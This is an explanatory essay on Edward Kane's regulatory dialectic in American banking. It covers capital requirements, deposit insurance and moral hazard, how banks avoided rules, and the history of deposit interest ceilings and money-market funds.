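# The regulatory dialectic: how regulated firms avoid rules and regulators respond, in finance and AI

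## Why banks are regulated and who regulates them

The American economist Edward Kane first set out the regulatory dialectic in the 1970s to explain how financial regulation changes over time. In this cycle, a government imposes a rule, the firms under the rule find legal ways round it, and the government writes another. Kane drew mostly on American banking, which still supplies most of the evidence, although the same problem now arises with companies that develop artificial intelligence. To understand the cycle, a reader needs to know what a bank's accounts look like, why governments restrict banks so heavily, and what the restrictions cost banks, because that cost gives them a reason to look for ways round the rules.

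### Bank capital

A bank takes deposits and lends out most of the money. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans. Depositors supplied $92 and can ask for it back. The owners supplied the other $8.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 | Deposits | $92 |
| | | Owners' capital | $8 |

The $8 is the bank's capital, which the bank has lent out along with everything else rather than kept in a vault. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for members of Congress, defines capital as the value of a bank's assets minus the value of its liabilities. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Capital Standards* explains that stockholders take losses before depositors and other creditors do, so capital works as a cushion.

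If some borrowers stop paying and the loans fall in value to $95, the bank still owes its depositors $92, so its capital drops to $3. The owners have lost more than 60 percent of their stake because the loans lost 5 percent of their value. If the loans fall to $92, the capital is gone. At $90, the bank owes $2 more than it owns, and somebody other than the owners has to take that loss.

Owners nonetheless have a reason to keep the cushion thin. Suppose the bank's $100 of loans earn 5 percent a year, its $92 of deposits cost 3 percent, and staff and buildings cost $1.24. The bank earns $5.00, pays depositors $2.76, and has $1.00 left after running costs, a 12.5 percent return on the owners' $8. If the owners had put in $4 and raised $96 from depositors, the profit would be $0.88, a 22 percent return. The thinner cushion gives the owners a higher return in a good year, but a loss of $4 instead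 of $8 would make the bank insolvent.

### Runs, deposit insurance and the safety net

Without insurance, depositors in a weak bank have good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The bank with $90 of loans and $92 of deposits has promised to repay every depositor in full on demand. Even if it can sell the loans for their full $90, the first depositors to ask get all their money and the holders of the last $2 get nothing. A depositor who merely suspects a shortfall therefore does well to withdraw early, and when many depositors do this at once, there is a bank run. Keeley and Furlong, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that runs occur because the face value of deposits exceeds the market value of the bank's assets and nobody has settled in advance which depositors own what is left. They considered this a real market failure, but they also remarked that the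 general belief in bank regulation rested on surprisingly little systematic analysis of why markets might fail in banking.

A bank run can hurt people who have no money in the bank, because a bank's failure can damage the local economy and spread to other banks, as happened in the Great Depression. Congress responded in 1933 with deposit insurance, under which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees that depositors get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The limit is $250,000 for individual accounts, according to *Who Regulates Whom?*, a guide to the American regulatory system (Labonte 2023). Banks pay for the insurance through premiums that vary with their risk, and the FDIC can draw up to $100 billion from the Treasury if its fund runs short.

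A depositor below the limit no longer has a reason to run, but also no longer has a reason to ask what the bank is doing with the money, and this second effect is the source of much later trouble. Suppose a bank has $92 of deposits, pays no interest on them, and can choose between two sets of loans. The safe loans will be worth $104 next year. The risky loans will be worth either $120 or $84, with equal odds, which is $102 on average. The risky loans are the worse investment, but the bank's owners make more from them on average. After repaying depositors, the owners keep $12 from the safe loans, and either $28 or nothing from the risky ones, an average of $14. In the bad case the FDIC has to cover the missing $8, so its average loss is $4.

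Uninsured depositors would have objected by withdrawing their money or demanding more interest, but insured depositors get their $92 either way. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once they are insured against the result.

In principle, the FDIC could solve the problem by charging the owners $4 for choosing the risky loans. Their average gain would then fall to $10, and they would prefer the safe loans. But the FDIC would have to recognise the risk before the loss occurred, and the bank knows its borrowers better than the FDIC does. The other solution is to make the owners put in more of their own money. With $20 of capital and $80 of deposits, the safe loans leave the owners $24. The risky ones leave them $40 or $4, an average of $22, so self-interest leads them to choose the safe loans.

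Deposit insurance is one part of what economists call the financial safety net, the set of arrangements that pass some bank losses to others. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supplies another part as lender of last resort, making short-term loans to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. The third part is emergency help that the law does not guarantee. The government and its agencies gave banks such help in past crises, including that of 2008, and investors can reasonably expect them to do so again. Jickling and Murphy (2009), in an earlier guide also titled *Who Regulates Whom?*, described the whole arrangement as a quid pro quo in which banks get insurance and in exchange accept rules about capital.

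### The main rules and their costs

A capital requirement is a minimum ratio of capital to assets. The simplest version in American law, the leverage ratio, treats all assets alike, while other versions require more capital against riskier assets. A bank needs a leverage ratio of at least 4 percent to count as adequately capitalized and 5 percent to count as well capitalized. The bank with $8 of capital and $100 of loans has a ratio of 8 percent. After the $5 loss, its ratio is 3 divided by 95, or about 3.2 percent, and federal law classes it as undercapitalized. It cannot pay dividends, it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it faces limits on growth. If losses reach about $6.12, the ratio falls to 2 percent, and the FDIC may end up taking over the bank while about $1.88 of the owners' money remains. Congress created these escalating penalties in 1991 so that regulators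 would step in before losses reached the insurance fund.

Uniform capital standards date only from the 1980s. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that weak capital alone did not justify an order against a bank, and Congress had to give regulators clear authority later that year.

At a 4 percent minimum, $8 of capital supports up to $200 of assets, but at 8 percent it supports only $100. To grow under the higher minimum, a bank must raise new capital or retain profits, and either lowers the return on each dollar invested. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2019) lists higher funding costs for banks and less credit for borrowers as the tradeoffs for fewer failures. An ordinary company's lenders would accept lower interest if the company had more capital. Insured depositors have no reason to do so, which makes extra capital look especially expensive to a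 bank's owners.

American law long imposed two kinds of interest-rate ceilings, which limit what a bank may pay its depositors. In the 1930s Congress forbade banks to pay interest on demand deposits, checking accounts that customers can withdraw from at any time. Kane (1977), in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, says the ban was meant to protect banks from "destructive" competition for these accounts. The ceilings on savings deposits that spread in the 1960s were meant instead to protect the profits of thrift institutions (the savings banks and savings-and-loan associations that specialised in home mortgages) and to keep mortgage rates low.

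While market rates stay low, a ceiling on deposit rates costs a bank little and may even help it, since no rival can outbid it for deposits. When market rates rise, the bank can lose deposits to higher returns elsewhere. Suppose the ceiling is 5 percent and the bank could lend at 9. It would be willing to pay 6 percent to keep a depositor who is about to leave, because it would still earn three cents a year on each dollar before expenses. Each bank then has a reason to get around a rule that protects banks as a group. Savers also lose the interest that the ceiling stops banks from paying. Kane noted that costs of this kind do not appear in the federal budget, so politicians tend to underestimate what such rules cost.

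Other rules restrict what a bank may do and where. A bank may engage in the "business of banking" and generally may not join with a commercial company such as a manufacturer or retailer. These limits are mainly meant to protect insured deposits from losses in riskier activities. They also make banks forgo profit, since banks must turn away business that their customers would bring them. For much of the twentieth century, the law also limited branches. Banks could not open branches across state lines in the first half of the century, and states set their own rules as well. Texas prohibited branching, while California and North Carolina allowed it statewide. A bank confined to one town depends on that town's savers and borrowers, even when there are better opportunities elsewhere.

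Many owners got around these limits with a bank holding company, a parent company that owns one or more banks and sometimes other businesses. Because each subsidiary is legally a separate firm, a parent could own several banks where a single bank could not open several branches, and it could own a business that the bank itself could not enter. Congress later restricted these companies, as Eisenbeis (2023) recounts in *Professor Edward J. Kane, 1935–2023*. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covered companies that held 25 percent or more of at least two banks and confined them to activities closely related to banking. Congress extended the law to companies with a single bank in 1970. Since 1999, holding companies that meet certain conditions have been allowed to own securities and insurance firms as well as banks, with each activity in its own subsidiary.

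### The agencies and their overlaps

Several bodies enforce these rules. A bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, which it can get from the federal government or a state. Banks with federal charters are called national banks. Who supervises a bank depends largely on its charter.

| Agency | Founded | Main role in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 1863 | Charters and supervises national banks and, since the Dodd-Frank Act, federally chartered thrifts |
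| Federal Reserve | 1913 | Supervises holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System; lends to banks in need |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 1933 | Insures deposits, winds up failed banks, and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System and state-chartered thrifts |
| State banking regulators | Varies | Charter and supervise state banks |

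Thrifts used to have their own regulators. Until 1989 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board oversaw federal savings-and-loan associations, and the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation insured their deposits. After the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s, Congress replaced the board with the Office of Thrift Supervision. It abolished that office through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The thrift charter began as a narrow licence for mortgage lending, but by 2010, Labonte observes, large thrift companies differed little from large bank companies.

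The regulators' responsibilities overlap mainly because Congress added agencies one crisis at a time and seldom removed any. It created the Federal Reserve after the Panic of 1907 and the FDIC after the bank failures of the Depression. For example, Ohio supervises the banks it charters. If one of those banks has joined the Federal Reserve System and belongs to a holding company, the Federal Reserve is its primary federal regulator and also oversees the parent. The FDIC has authority over the bank because it insures the deposits. If the bank has more than $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also created by the Dodd-Frank Act, examines how it treats its customers. If the bank switches to a national charter, the Comptroller becomes its primary regulator, though its borrowers may notice no difference.

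That last possibility arises because jurisdiction generally depends on a firm's type of charter and not on what the firm does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). Two firms in the same line of business can therefore have different regulators and different rules. A new bank picks its regulator when it picks its charter. The agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, withdraw its charter or deposit insurance, or seize it. Given these powers, a bank is much better off finding a lawful way to escape a rule than openly disobeying it.

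### Edward Kane

Kane (1935–2023) studied this behaviour, and the agencies that try to contain it, throughout his career. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960, held a chair in banking and monetary economics at Ohio State University from 1972 to 1992, then moved to Boston College. Boston College (2023) credits him with the phrase "zombie bank", for an insolvent bank that keeps operating, and with warning before the savings-and-loan collapse that taxpayers would have to pay for it. In 1975 he was a visitor at the FDIC, where he met Eisenbeis, who headed a research unit there. Eisenbeis thought Kane's work on the cycle deserved a Nobel Prize, though he was also Kane's friend for nearly fifty years.

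Kane described the cycle in a public lecture at Ohio State on April 30, 1976, and published it the following year. He was arguing against proposals to steer credit towards favoured borrowers such as home buyers and small businesses. He argued that lenders and borrowers would relabel their loans or move their business to markets the controls did not reach, and that they would get better at this the longer the controls lasted. The same argument applies to every rule described above, and it raises the question of whether a rule can keep working when those it binds adapt to it.

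## The cycle of regulation, avoidance and re-regulation

Kane argued that a control on prices or credit usually loses its force if it stays in place long enough. His argument rests on several premises about politics and markets. Each premise holds only under certain conditions, so we can check whether a proposed rule meets them.

### The argument of 1977

The cycle begins with people who dislike a market's result. In the mid-1970s these were would-be borrowers who lost out when money was tight and wanted the government to steer credit towards them. Kane compares such groups to baseball players who appeal an umpire's call to a higher authority. Legislators have reason to agree, since they can win votes by imposing controls and again by repealing them once the costs are plain. If the costs appear only after the next election, a legislator can gain from supporting even a harmful control. This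 requires a group with enough at stake to organise, and costs that voters do not see at first. Even successful firms ask for regulation, for example to keep newcomers out of their industry.

The premise is that the control makes people act against their own interest. Suppose a bank can lend $1 million to a property developer at 10 percent or to equally reliable home buyers at 8 percent. A rule that steers the money to the home buyers costs the bank $20,000 a year. If home buyers also paid 10 percent, the rule would cost the bank nothing, and the bank would have no reason to avoid it. The premise also fails when people share a rule's purpose and accept some loss to serve it. Kane doubted that such restraint would last. He thought economists stood apart in refusing to assume that anyone can write a loophole-proof rule or that people will act against their interest for long.

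People can avoid a rule only if it leaves out some close substitute for the transaction it forbids. Credit offers many such substitutes, because a loan contract shows little about what the borrower ends up buying. Kane wrote that steering the economy through restrictions on bank lending is like pushing heavy stones with "a very long and very flexible stick". Suppose a company has $1 million in cash and wants to build a factory, which the government favours, and buy land for a quick resale, which the government does not. Each costs $1 million. If banks may not lend for the land, the company can pay for it in cash and borrow for the factory. The bank reports a loan for an approved purpose, and the company still gets both.

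The chairman of the Federal Reserve made a similar prediction about an actual bill, H.R. 3161, which would have favoured "national priority uses" of credit. Burns (1975), in *Outline of Statement by Arthur F. Burns*, told a House committee that two sections of the bill applied only to insured banks, and that borrowers those banks turned away could go elsewhere. He expected "myriad adjustments in other lending markets" to frustrate the program. Burns opposed the bill and had learned of it only the evening before, so his forecast mainly shows what informed people expected.

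One bank cannot defeat a national control unless others copy it. Kane argued that they do, because over time people find better loopholes and news of them spreads. Suppose 100 lenders would each lend $10 million for purposes the government wants to discourage, and a rule prohibits those loans. In the first year, 10 lenders know how to relabel the loans, and each spends $200,000 on lawyers and paperwork to do it. The rule stops $900 million of lending, and avoidance wastes $2 million. By the fourth year, 70 lenders know the method, so the rule stops only $300 million and avoidance wastes $14 million. The waste per million dollars of lending stopped has risen from about $2,200 to about $46,700.

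Kane calls results such as the wasted legal work unintended effects, and he concluded that they become more important relative to the intended effects the longer "a given control" remains in force. This conclusion concerns a control that stays the same. If officials outlaw the relabelling in the second year, what the lenders know becomes worthless and they have to search again. Whether the rule becomes less effective then depends on whether lenders find new methods faster than officials close off old ones. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) later argued that firms adapt faster than agencies do.

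When a control falls short in its first months, its supporters blame poor enforcement, and legislators come to see its success as a test of their own authority. They add penalties and reporting requirements and ban one legal dodge after another. H.R. 3161 illustrates how far controls might have to extend. Besides its provisions for insured banks, the bill would have let the President regulate credit from any lender, including insurance companies and department stores. Burns thought that only comprehensive controls could work, but he doubted that its drafters meant to hand over so much power. This part of the argument assumes that legislators first attribute failure to bad administration. If they blamed the control itself from the start, they would repeal it instead of extending it.

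Kane argued that people eventually do blame the control. Its benefits shrink, its costs become obvious even to ordinary citizens, and the coalition behind it weakens while its opponents gain strength. The opponents still have to win a political fight to repeal it, and a few well-placed supporters can keep a control in place after it has stopped being useful. Businesses that grew up around a loophole may join those supporters, as Kane feared would happen with the ceilings on deposit interest. The claim that people will eventually blame the control is the least secure of his premises. It requires the costs to become visible, but he also held that politicians underestimate these costs because they are diffuse and hard to measure. A control could therefore do harm for decades before enough people noticed, while controls and market adaptation, in his phrase, "chase each other round and round".

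### Thesis, antithesis and synthesis

Kane called this process dialectical, and in later work he borrowed labels associated with the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. A thesis provokes its opposite, the antithesis, and the conflict between them produces a synthesis. In the conference slides *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) identified regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis. The history of American bank holding companies fits these labels. Limits on branching were the thesis, parent companies that owned several banks were the antithesis, and the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 was the synthesis.

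In practice, the "synthesis" is whatever rule comes next, though the word suggests progress. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, a paper on bank-like business that escapes the controls on banks, describes dialectics as an art of reaching the truth by overcoming contradictions, or at least lessening them, which might lead a reader to expect each new rule to absorb the lessons of the last round. But the same paper describes endless action and reaction, and the slides of 2011 put "new thesis" in brackets after "synthesis".

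The new rule may well be better than the old one. When Congress extended the Bank Holding Company Act to companies with a single bank in 1970, it closed a gap in the 1956 law. The new rule may also be a retreat, as when Congress loosened the limits on holding companies in 1999. To judge progress, one has to compare the harm and the cost under successive rules, because neither the dialectic's labels nor the number of rounds shows whether regulation has improved. If one rule prevents 10 percent of some harm and its replacement prevents 40 percent, regulation has improved, even if firms start looking for ways around the replacement the next day.

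The paper of 2012 also restates the cycle as a game. The players are financiers, regulators, lobbyists, politicians, customers, credit-rating firms and taxpayers, and they differ in what they know, what they want and how skilled they are. Kane sorts their moves into three types:

- Regulators adjust a rule.
- Firms lighten the burden through lobbying, disinformation and avoidance, which they do quickly and inventively.
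- Regulators re-regulate, usually after considerable time.

The slides add that re-regulation often follows a crisis. They also include lobbying, along with avoidance, as a way to reduce a rule's burden, whereas the 1976 lecture focused mostly on loopholes and the politics of the coalition that wanted the rule.

Kane says that this game has "no stationary equilibrium", meaning a state in which no player could gain by changing course while the others stay put. The game would reach one if banks had found the cheapest response to a rule and the regulator had no better rule to offer. Kane also notes that nobody can fully know the possible moves in advance. His claim that the game never settles is plausible for an industry that keeps inventing new contracts, but he asserts it without deriving it. He explains in a footnote that the model could be formalized and that the paper offers only a narrative.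 Without the formal version, nobody can check which assumptions rule out an equilibrium.

The claim also fits poorly with Kane's 1976 lecture, in which he allowed that the conflict "can resolve itself in numerous ways". The two statements are compatible if one applies to a single control and the other to the whole relationship between a government and an industry. For instance, Congress and the states ended Prohibition in 1933, but governments went on regulating the sale of alcohol.

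### Avoidance and evasion

A firm can avoid a rule it dislikes by keeping to the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, or evade the rule by breaking it and hoping to escape detection or punishment. Kane illustrates the difference with parents who forbid television after nine o'clock. A defiant child evades the rule by switching the television on anyway. Another child avoids it by watching a film on a tablet and, when caught, points out that a tablet is not a television. Parents hope for a third kind of child, who has come to agree that sleep matters and goes to bed without any enforcement.

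How a child responds to a rule depends on how much the child dislikes it and on the drawbacks of each way of escaping it. A child who avoids the rule also has a clear conscience, and may even feel proud of the trick. Kane thought that banks, securities firms and insurers behave like this child.

The analogy does not extend to punishment, as he recognised. Parents can decide that using the tablet was disobedience and punish it as they would open defiance. A bank, unlike a child, can challenge a regulator in court and support politicians who promise friendlier rules. A regulator who punishes avoidance after the fact therefore runs risks that a parent does not, which makes avoidance safer for a bank than for a child.

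Prohibition, the American ban on alcoholic drink from 1920 to 1933, is Kane's example of a rule that failed mainly because people evaded it. All but two state legislatures eventually ratified the constitutional amendment behind it. Alcohol remained legal on medical prescription, but most of the unmet demand moved to bootleggers, who sold it illegally. Kane calls this the "balloon principle", because squeezing a balloon in one place pushes the gas to another. Within a decade the public had seen organised crime grow, poor and sometimes dangerous drink, and a general contempt for the law, and the coalition behind the ban fell apart.

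The episode supports his account of how coalitions collapse more than his account of loopholes, because the people who defeated Prohibition mostly did not need loopholes. Lenders and borrowers, by contrast, can often get what they want legally.

The line between avoidance and evasion is less clear than in these examples when a transaction obeys the text of a rule but has little purpose except to get round it. Kane describes one that banks used in the 1970s, when the law forbade them to pay interest on checking accounts. Suppose a company keeps $1 million in its account and agrees with the bank on a minimum balance of $100,000. The bank's computer automatically sells the company $900,000 of marketable securities and promises to buy them back the next day for $900,123. The extra $123 is a day's interest at about 5 percent a year. On paper, the bank has paid nothing on the deposit and has only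 sold securities and bought them back at a slightly higher price, which bankers call a repurchase agreement.

On a literal reading, this is avoidance, because the law restricted interest on deposits and the company's money was not in a deposit overnight. A judge who looked at the substance might instead find that the bank had paid interest under another name and so had broken the law. The bank's defenders could reply that the company really did hold securities overnight, which would matter if the bank failed before morning. The same conduct could therefore be classed as avoidance or as a violation, depending on how an authority reads the rule and how much weight it gives to such side effects, and the firm may not learn which until later.

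Kane partly concedes the point in a footnote about income tax. He writes that legal avoidance is no more disreputable in a bank than in the elected officials and other wealthy people who avoid tax, although the tax authority sometimes finds afterwards that they went too far. So the distinction is useful for describing a firm's intentions and for cases far from the line, but a firm near the line cannot use it to determine whether it is safe.

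### Self-suasion

Firms can also act before any binding rule exists. Government officials sometimes use moral suasion, urging banks to behave in a certain way without specifying a penalty. When industry leaders fear stronger measures, they may urge their own members to show restraint, which Kane calls self-suasion. If this public show of concern is convincing enough, demand for a law may fade. The industry then keeps control of the rules and can relax them later.

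Kane's main example came from 1974, when critics accused banks of lending to speculators while other borrowers went short. On September 16, the Federal Advisory Council, a statutory group of leading bankers that advises the Federal Reserve, issued a Statement on Bank Lending Practices. It advised banks on which borrowers and purposes to favour, and it discouraged speculative loans. The Federal Reserve surveyed banks about the statement's effect in December 1974 and March 1975. Most said they did not approve loans for speculation. Of those that admitted making them, most claimed to be cutting back significantly, and no bank reported a significant increase. Kane gave these answers little weight because the questions were loosely worded and encouraged the answers that the banks gave.

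In 1975 bankers and the Federal Reserve lobbied hard against legislation that would have turned the Council's criteria into law. In February 1976, 17 months after the Statement, Burns told a House committee that the guidelines against speculative lending were "dormant". Kane considered the Statement a placebo that had served its purpose once the political danger passed.

The dates fit that reading, but the guidelines may instead have lapsed because the squeeze that had prompted them was over. Burns testified in February 1975 that he knew of no shortage of credit for creditworthy borrowers and did not believe that much credit was going to speculation. He also said that the Federal Reserve had already brought short-term interest rates down sharply. But he was arguing against a bill at the time, so his testimony does not settle the matter either. Bank loan records from before and after the Statement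 could show whether lending had changed, which surveys with leading questions cannot.

Kane accepted that some self-regulation comes from a sincere change of mind, and that some of it provides an effective remedy. It does not always prevent government regulation, or the United States would have far fewer regulatory agencies. But stock exchanges and insurers had used it for this purpose often enough that he called it the usual first line of defence against new regulation.

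### Loopholes as entitlements

Firms discover some loopholes after a rule takes effect, but by 2012 Kane had come to think that many are deliberate. In far too many cases, Kane wrote, skilled lobbyists write loopholes into the rule while legislators and regulators are still drafting it, and the industry then regards them as entitlements. The public can understand the rule, which is in plain language and large print, but cannot easily understand the exceptions in the fine print.

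The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was his example. Congress left many of the most disputed questions to the agencies, which had to write hundreds of detailed rules. More than 18 months later, they had not settled how to limit banks' trading on their own account, how to regulate derivatives, or how much extra capital the largest firms should hold. The delays gave lobbyists more chances to soften the law and left the old practices in place.

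This shows that the industry had the opportunity to insert loopholes, but not that lobbyists wrote any particular one. Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw a new product, and others because legislators had a good reason to exempt someone. Telling these cases apart would require tracing an exception through the drafts to find out who proposed it and why, which the paper does not do. The difference matters to regulators because nobody defends an oversight until firms start to use it, so a regulator who acts early can close it with little opposition, while an exception that an industry fought for has defenders from the first day.

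Deliberate loopholes also complicate the definition of avoidance. If legislators knowingly agreed to an exception, a firm that uses it does what they allowed, and it is hard to say whose purpose the firm defeats. Kane would presumably reply that the public heard only the stated purpose. On that view, the public was deceived when Congress passed the law, and the firm only benefits from that deception.

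A loophole can also become an entitlement through use. Kane describes CDARS, a service that the firm Promontory runs for banks. The FDIC insures each depositor for up to $250,000 per bank, so a customer who deposits $1 million in one bank has $750,000 uninsured. CDARS spreads the money over four banks so that all of it is insured. The other three banks send back matching amounts of their own customers' money, so the first bank's total deposits stay the same. One depositor could get as much as $50 million of coverage this way. More than 3,000 institutions had joined, and Kane concluded that such wide use creates something like a squatter's right, since authorities are reluctant to undo an arrangement that so many firms rely on.

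He also objected that Promontory collected the fees while the FDIC bore the cost of the extra insurance. He had no figures for that cost, and said he wanted to know how many of these deposits had been in banks that failed.

### Where Kane expected rules to hold

Kane's 1976 lecture attacked price controls, rationing and rules about who may borrow, but he had no objection in principle to open taxes and subsidies. If the government wants more housing, for example, it can pay part of the buyer's costs, and then nobody has to act against their own interest. Kane also left room for explicitly temporary controls that answer an urgent national problem, although he thought even short-lived credit controls had a weak case. He argued that whoever runs such a control should keep checking whether its benefits still exceed its costs and end it when they do not. In his 2011 slides, he returned to this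 theme and compared regulation to a medical treatment that may have a "golden moment" but seldom helps every patient at all times.

Rules can also last when the community supports them. Kane wrote that without broad support, sanctions cannot work and officials tend to fall seriously behind the people they regulate. The people who could break or dodge a rule must think that they should obey it. Legislative votes can be a poor measure of this support, since nearly every state legislature ratified the Prohibition amendment and ordinary drinkers ignored it. Kane added that opponents can wear down the consensus through education and politics, and that they have more time to do so the longer a control lasts.

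His broadest exception is that "good economic laws should survive the collision" between a law and the market's response to it. This is true by definition if a good law is simply one that survives, but it is a real prediction if "good" means that the benefits exceed the costs after people have adapted, which is close to the test he proposed for credit controls. His own account of politics gives reasons to doubt that prediction. In that account, well-placed supporters can preserve a bad control, so well-placed opponents can presumably destroy a good one, particularly when its benefits are spread thinly over many people who do not know that they receive them.

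Kane's advice also changed with the kind of rule. In 1977 he wanted the government to reject credit controls and remove the ceilings on deposit interest. In 2012, writing about banks that pass their losses to taxpayers, he wanted regular estimates of what taxpayers stood to lose and a more independent federal research office to examine new financial contracts for hidden risks. He still expected firms to find ways around the rules, but he no longer treated this as a reason to give up the rules. The country could do without credit controls, which aimed to move loans from one borrower to another, but limits on bank risk protect taxpayers, who remain exposed to the banks' losses whether or not the limits work well.

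## Bans on paying interest, from bank deposits to stablecoins

American limits on deposit interest went through Kane's full cycle, from the Banking Act of 1933 to the repeal of the last restriction in 2011. The 1933 act banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rates banks paid on savings, which it did through Regulation Q. Broaddus recounts in *Financial Innovation in the United States* (Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 1985) that the bank failures of the Depression had persuaded many people that banks competed too hard. Some historians now put more of the blame on the Federal Reserve for supplying too few reserves to the banking system. In 1966 the government extended the savings ceilings to thrifts.

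The main moves, in rough order, were:

| Rule | How banks and savers avoided it | How the government responded |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on checking interest, 1933 | Free services and cheap loans for depositors | Mostly left them alone |
| Ban on checking interest | Large marketable certificates of deposit, from 1961 | Kept them under the savings ceiling, then exempted them in 1970 and 1973 |
| Savings ceilings, extended to thrifts in 1966 | Overseas borrowing and other new sources of funds, late 1960s | Redefined each one as a deposit |
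| Ban on checking interest | NOW accounts, from 1972 | Allowed them nationwide from the end of 1980 |
| Savings ceilings | Money-market funds, 1970s | Phased out the ceilings between 1980 and 1986 |
| Ban on checking interest | Automated overnight repurchase agreements, 1970s | Repealed the ban in 2011 |

### Free services and large certificates

A bank that may not pay interest can still compete for an account by offering the customer other benefits. Banks sold bookkeeping and payment services to valued depositors well below cost, and promised them loans on good terms even when money was tight. Kane called this implicit interest. Suppose a company keeps $500,000 in a checking account and the bank earns 6 percent on the money, or $30,000 a year. If the bank runs the company's payroll for free, and this saves the company $20,000 a year, the company has in effect earned 4 percent. To stop this,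 regulators would have had to decide the proper price of every service a bank sells. They did restrict cruder gifts, such as the appliances and flatware banks gave to people who opened savings accounts.

A company that already gets all the free bookkeeping it needs would rather have cash. By the late 1950s many large companies had found ways to keep less money in checking accounts, and the big banks needed those deposits. The banks responded in 1961 by offering the large negotiable certificate of deposit, a receipt for money left with the bank for a fixed period at interest. An ordinary time deposit paid no interest if it lasted less than 30 days, and the depositor could not transfer it. The holder of a negotiable certificate could sell it at any time, so the money was nearly as easy to reach as a checking balance. A company with $1 million to spare for two weeks could buy a certificate with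 two weeks left and, at 4 percent a year, earn about $1,500.

The certificates still came under the savings ceiling, which mattered little until 1966, when market rates rose well above it and banks lost deposits to Treasury bills and other investments. Broaddus describes the years that followed as a "cat and mouse" game. Banks borrowed dollars from their overseas affiliates, had their holding companies issue short-term IOUs, or used repurchase agreements. After a brief delay, the Federal Reserve would define each new source of money as a deposit and apply the ceiling to it, and banks would try another.

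The regulator responded fairly quickly in these rounds but could not keep up, because each new definition covered one source of money and left others open. Writing rules faster also would not have kept large depositors in banks. A corporate treasurer with $1 million could easily buy Treasury bills directly, so a ceiling below the Treasury bill rate mostly drove the money away from banks. In 1970 the government lifted the ceiling on short-maturity certificates of $100,000 or more, and in 1973 it did the same for longer ones.

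Those exemptions did not help a household with $1,000. The first innovation to help ordinary customers directly came from New England thrifts, which wanted to compete with banks for checking accounts. From 1972 they offered the NOW (negotiable order of withdrawal) account, a savings account that paid interest and let customers pay a shop or a landlord with a signed order that worked like a check. Because the account was legally a savings deposit, the ban on paying interest on demand deposits did not apply to it.

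### Money-market funds

A money-market fund collects small sums from many people and lends the total for short periods at market rates. Suppose 10,000 savers put in $2,000 each. The fund has $20 million and can buy 200 bank certificates of deposit of $100,000 each, which no longer have an interest-rate ceiling. If the certificates pay 12.5 percent and the fund keeps half a percentage point for its costs, each saver earns 12 percent. Some of the money may return to the bank the savers left, which now pays 12.5 percent for it.

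A saver with $2,000 can compare that fund with a savings account capped at 5 percent in a year when prices rise by 10 percent:

| | Savings account | Money-market fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 5% | 12% |
| Balance after one year | $2,100 | $2,240 |
| Value in the first year's prices | $1,909 | $2,036 |
| Federal deposit insurance | Yes | No |

The saver ends up poorer with the account and slightly ahead with the fund. The fund's lack of insurance is a drawback, but a saver who cares only about the average outcome would prefer the bank only if they saw at least a 6 percent chance of losing everything in the fund. That would be a strange belief about a fund that held high-quality short-term assets. But when market rates are 5 percent, the same fund pays 4.5 percent and the saver has no reason to leave the bank.

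Kane counted $3.7 billion in these funds in December 1975 and thought that they threatened to "double and triple in size". Figures in Broaddus's paper, which may not cover exactly the same funds, show that they first stood still and then grew far more than that:

| Year | Assets of money-market funds |
|---|---|
| 1977 | $3.3 billion |
| 1980 | $76.3 billion |
| 1981 | $186.9 billion |

Broaddus gives two causes from outside banking for the funds' growth. Inflation rose to more than 13 percent in 1980 and pulled market rates up with it. From the end of 1976 those rates stayed above the ceiling on ordinary passbook savings accounts, which they had earlier exceeded only for a time. The cost of computing also fell by about 25 percent a year from the mid-1960s to 1980, a pace that over fifteen years reduces it to little more than 1 percent of the original. The funds needed cheap computing to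 keep records for thousands of small accounts. The ceiling gave savers a reason to leave, but the funds might have remained a minor business if prices had been stable and computers expensive.

The government tried for some years to shut off the alternatives. It raised the minimum purchase of short-term government securities so that small savers could not buy them directly, and it stopped households from lending in the market where banks lend to each other overnight. In 1974 some companies planned to sell floating-rate notes that holders could cash in every six months. They agreed, under threat of congressional action, to suspend that right for the first two years. In March 1976 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC proposed to forbid banks to pay above-ceiling rates on pooled money. Kane objected that this would hurt the banks far more than the customers of money-market funds, who could keep using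 the funds.

### The end of the ceilings

A presidential commission had recommended in 1971 phasing out all ceilings on time deposits within five years, but the last ones weren't removed until 1986. In 1978 regulators let banks and thrifts sell a six-month certificate with a ceiling that moved with the Treasury bill rate. Savers liked it, but money market funds kept growing, and banks pressed Congress for more freedom to pay interest. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of March 1980 gave regulators six years to remove the remaining ceilings. It also allowed individuals, though not corporations, to hold NOW accounts anywhere in the country from the end of that year.

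The funds more than doubled in the year after the 1980 act, because most savings accounts still could not match their returns. The Garn-St. Germain Act of 1982 authorised an insured account that paid market rates and resembled a money-market fund. Banks and thrifts introduced it that December, and within months it held about $350 billion, while the money in the funds fell markedly. This is some of the best evidence that the ceilings had caused the exodus, since many savers returned when banks could offer a competitive rate. But $350 billion is far more than the funds had ever held, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, including the banks' own lower-paying accounts. Broaddus notes that the funds were holding their ground again by 1984, so savers still found them useful after banks could pay market rates.

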